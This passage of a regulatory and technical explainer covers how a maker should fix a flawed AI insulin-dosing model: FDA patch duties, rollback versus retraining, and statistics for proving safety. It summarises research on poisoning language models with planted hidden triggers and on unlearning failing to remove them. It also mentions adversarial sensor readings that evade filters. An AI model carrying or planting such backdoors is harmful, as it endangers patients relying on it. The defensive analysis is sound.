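MITRE explains that CVSS was designed with office computers in mind, so it doesn't prompt analysts to consider whether a device can still do its essential job or what would happen to the patient. Under an FDA contract, MITRE wrote a set of questions and decision diagrams for choosing the ratings with clinical use in mind. The FDA qualified this tool in October 2020, according to MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*. The tool should make analysts more consistent, but it doesn't change the CVSS formula. The maker should therefore use CVSS for exploitability, rate the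 harm separately as the 2016 guidance suggests, and explain in its advisory why a flaw rated "medium" needs an urgent fix.

### The two patch duties

Section 524B requires makers to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle they can justify, and critical ones "as soon as possible." The FDA counts some vulnerabilities as "known unacceptable" even when their risk to patients is controlled, and patching them may serve mainly to keep the software maintainable. Risk is one of the main factors in setting the cycle's length. The agency contrasts a connected thermometer with a surgical robot, but adds that an attacker might use a low-risk device to reach other devices. An insulin controller is closer to the robot, so a maker that chooses a three-month cycle should be able to explain why a shorter one would do more harm than good.

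The overdose pattern is critical, so the maker can't hold the fix until January's retraining. Congress set no deadline in days for the fix. The 60 days in the 2016 guidance apply to the reporting exception, which is separate from the statutory duty, so waiting that long may be too slow if a safe fix was ready in a week.

### Do new weights count as a patch?

In a footnote to the 2026 guidance, the FDA describes an update or patch that satisfies the statute as "an action that modifies device code to address a cyber risk". The agency's glossary similarly describes a patch as a repair to "a piece of programming", usually a replacement for or insertion in compiled code. Replacing the weights does not change the app's code, so on a strict reading, a maker that answers the researcher's report with retrained weights has changed the therapy without supplying a patch.

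The stronger argument is that the duty to patch covers a model's weights as well as its code. The statute requires updates and patches "to the device" and doesn't mention code, which appears only in nonbinding FDA guidance. The glossary in that guidance defines an update as a modification to a device's software, which on the better reading includes the weights. This reading also fits the duty's purpose, because if the dangerous behavior comes from the weights, replacing them can remove the weakness, while changing the surrounding code may only contain it.

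Even if weights don't count, the maker still has to deal with the flaw, because the duty covers vulnerabilities in any type of file. It could comply by adding a stricter dose limit in code. It can also avoid the argument by releasing the new weights with a small code change that makes the app refuse the October file. That change also stops an attacker from reinstalling the faulty model.

Whether the fix needs FDA review may matter more in practice. The FDA typically doesn't review routine security patches in advance, but a significant change to a device's design can require a new 510(k). The agency aims to review an ordinary 510(k) in 90 days, which is longer than the 60 days for the fix, and a special 510(k) in about 30. Retrained weights that fall within an authorized predetermined change control plan need no submission. For anything else, the maker should contact the FDA as soon as it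 has confirmed the report.

### Comparing the possible fixes

| Fix | Likely time | Effect on the overdose pattern | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter runtime limit | Days | Reduces the dose, including for patterns nobody has found | Slower treatment of high glucose |
| Input filter | Days to weeks | Blocks the pattern and close variants | Rejects some genuine readings |
| Rollback to July's weights | Hours to days | Removes it if July's model doesn't share it | Loses October's improvements |
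| Retraining with corrective records | Weeks | Probably removes it, but needs testing | Changes doses in other situations |
| Removing bad records and retraining | Weeks | Removes it if those records caused it | The same, and some useful data may go too |

An input filter could interrupt dosing too often, even though the maker knows exactly which readings to reject. The app checks 288 sets of readings a day for each patient, so a filter that wrongly rejected one set in 1,000 would interrupt a patient's dosing about once every three and a half days. If the maker narrows the filter to avoid this, the researcher may only have to shift each reading by a few points to get around it.

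Rollback is the best immediate fix for the example maker if July's model doesn't have the same flaw. To check, the maker replays the pattern and a few thousand variants on that model. If the proposed doses stay close to 0.8 units, the maker can restore July's model within a day. Otherwise, it has to rely on a stricter limit until it has a new model.

Neither measure corrects the pairing process. The maker needs to fix that in its own code, and the sensor company may also need to change its firmware, because the transmitter could otherwise send other false readings to any model.

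### What retraining and unlearning remove

Retraining can remove one problem and create another. The small model with one weight, which calculates the dose as $d = kx$, shows how. Its ten honest records describe patients who were 100 mg/dL above target and needed 2 units, so $k = 0.020$. Suppose the maker discovers that a false reading of 200 above target causes an overdose, and adds one corrective record in which that reading calls for no insulin:

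$$k = \frac{2{,}000 + 200 \times 0}{100{,}000 + 200^2} = \frac{2{,}000}{140{,}000} = 0.0143$$

The dose for the false reading falls from 4 units to 2.9, which is still far too much. An ordinary patient 100 mg/dL above target now gets 1.43 units instead of 2 and stays about 29 mg/dL above target. A neural network has more freedom to change its response to one pattern without disturbing the rest, but the training settings don't show whether it has done so, so the maker has to test the new model on ordinary situations as well as the reported one.

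If bad records caused the flaw, the most dependable remedy is to remove them and retrain from scratch, but this works only if the maker finds all of them. Adding more good data may not be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden trigger in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

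Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining a model from scratch. The maker gives the finished model a short extra round of training to remove what it learned from chosen records. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, with several kinds of poisoning. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoned data, even with a relatively large amount of computation, and offered little benefit over retraining.

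An unlearned behavior can also come back. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods in language models. The paper studied deliberate attempts to recover dangerous knowledge, so the result doesn't show that ordinary retraining would revive an overdose pattern, but it gives the example maker a reason to retest for the pattern every quarter.

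All three studies used models very different from a glucose controller, which may have only thousands of weights and train in hours. Unlearning is less reliable than full retraining, and the main reason to use it is that retraining takes too much time and computing power. The maker of a small model therefore has little to gain from unlearning.

### How long it takes to show that the fix is safe

Testing can show quickly that the new weights handle the six readings correctly. It takes much longer to show that they haven't introduced some other rare overdose. Suppose severe events occur at a rate of $r$ per patient-day. The chance of seeing none in $n$ patient-days is $(1-r)^n$, or approximately $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

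$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To rule out a rate above one severe event per 10,000 patient-days, the maker needs 30,000 patient-days without a severe event. With 1,000 patients, that takes 30 days. The table also includes the natural rate of the overdose pattern, one per 50,000.

| Patients using the new weights | Days to rule out more than 1 per 10,000 | Days to rule out more than 1 per 50,000 |
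|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 15 |

A gradual release that reaches 100 people for a week and then 1,000 for a second week produces only 7,700 patient-days. If nothing goes wrong, the maker can rule out a failure rate above about one in 2,600 patient-days, which is nearly 20 times the rate of the flaw the update is meant to fix. To rule out a rate above one in 50,000 within 60 days, the maker would have to give the new weights to 2,500 people from the first day.

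These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the maker hears about every severe event and events are independent, whereas some patients have far more low glucose than others. A good model can also fail the test by chance. If its true rate is one event per 20,000 patient-days, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 patient-days without an event. After one event, the maker would need about 47,000 patient-days in total to support the same claim.

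Waiting also puts patients at risk. If 1,000 people tested the new weights for 30 days while the other 9,000 kept October's, the maker could expect five or six more natural overdoses among the 9,000, and all 9,000 would remain vulnerable to the transmitter attack. The maker therefore needs to protect patients before it has finished proving that the new model is safe.

### Protecting patients in the meantime

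The FDA accepts compensating controls, which are temporary protections that users apply themselves. In one of its examples, a company tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their network until a patch is ready. The insulin app's maker could tell patients to pair new sensors at home, away from strangers, and to do a finger-prick test if the readings start jumping up and down. Pairing at home makes the attack harder but does nothing about noisy sensors.

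A stricter dose limit covers both. If July's weights turn out to be unsafe, the maker could cap active insulin from the model's own corrections at 1 unit. The patient at 150 mg/dL would then fall to about 100 instead of 40, even if the pattern kept repeating. But someone at 210 who needs 2 units would get only 1 and stay near 160 unless they confirmed another dose by hand. For a few weeks, that is probably better than turning off automated dosing. The FDA wants interim measures to carry no more risk than the vulnerability, and patients who suddenly lose automation may have more dangerous lows than the flaw would have caused.

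Testing on stored records can replace part of the waiting. In three months, 10,000 users produce about 900,000 patient-days of readings, and the maker can run the new weights on all of them overnight. If the model never proposes a dangerous dose, the same formula gives an upper bound of one dangerous proposal per 300,000 patient-days. That bound applies only to situations like the recorded ones, and it doesn't measure injuries or cover attacks that never appeared in the records. The maker can also test the new weights on current readings by installing them on every phone in "shadow mode", where they calculate doses but the old model keeps control.

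Neither method shows how glucose would respond to a different dose, so the maker also needs to run simulations with the six readings, their variants and other false patterns. These can show whether the new model handles a known attack better without field testing, but the maker still needs the 30,000 patient-days to support a claim about how often real people will be harmed. The maker should release the fix once the replay, shadow and simulator tests agree, but keep the stricter limit until enough patient-days have accumulated.
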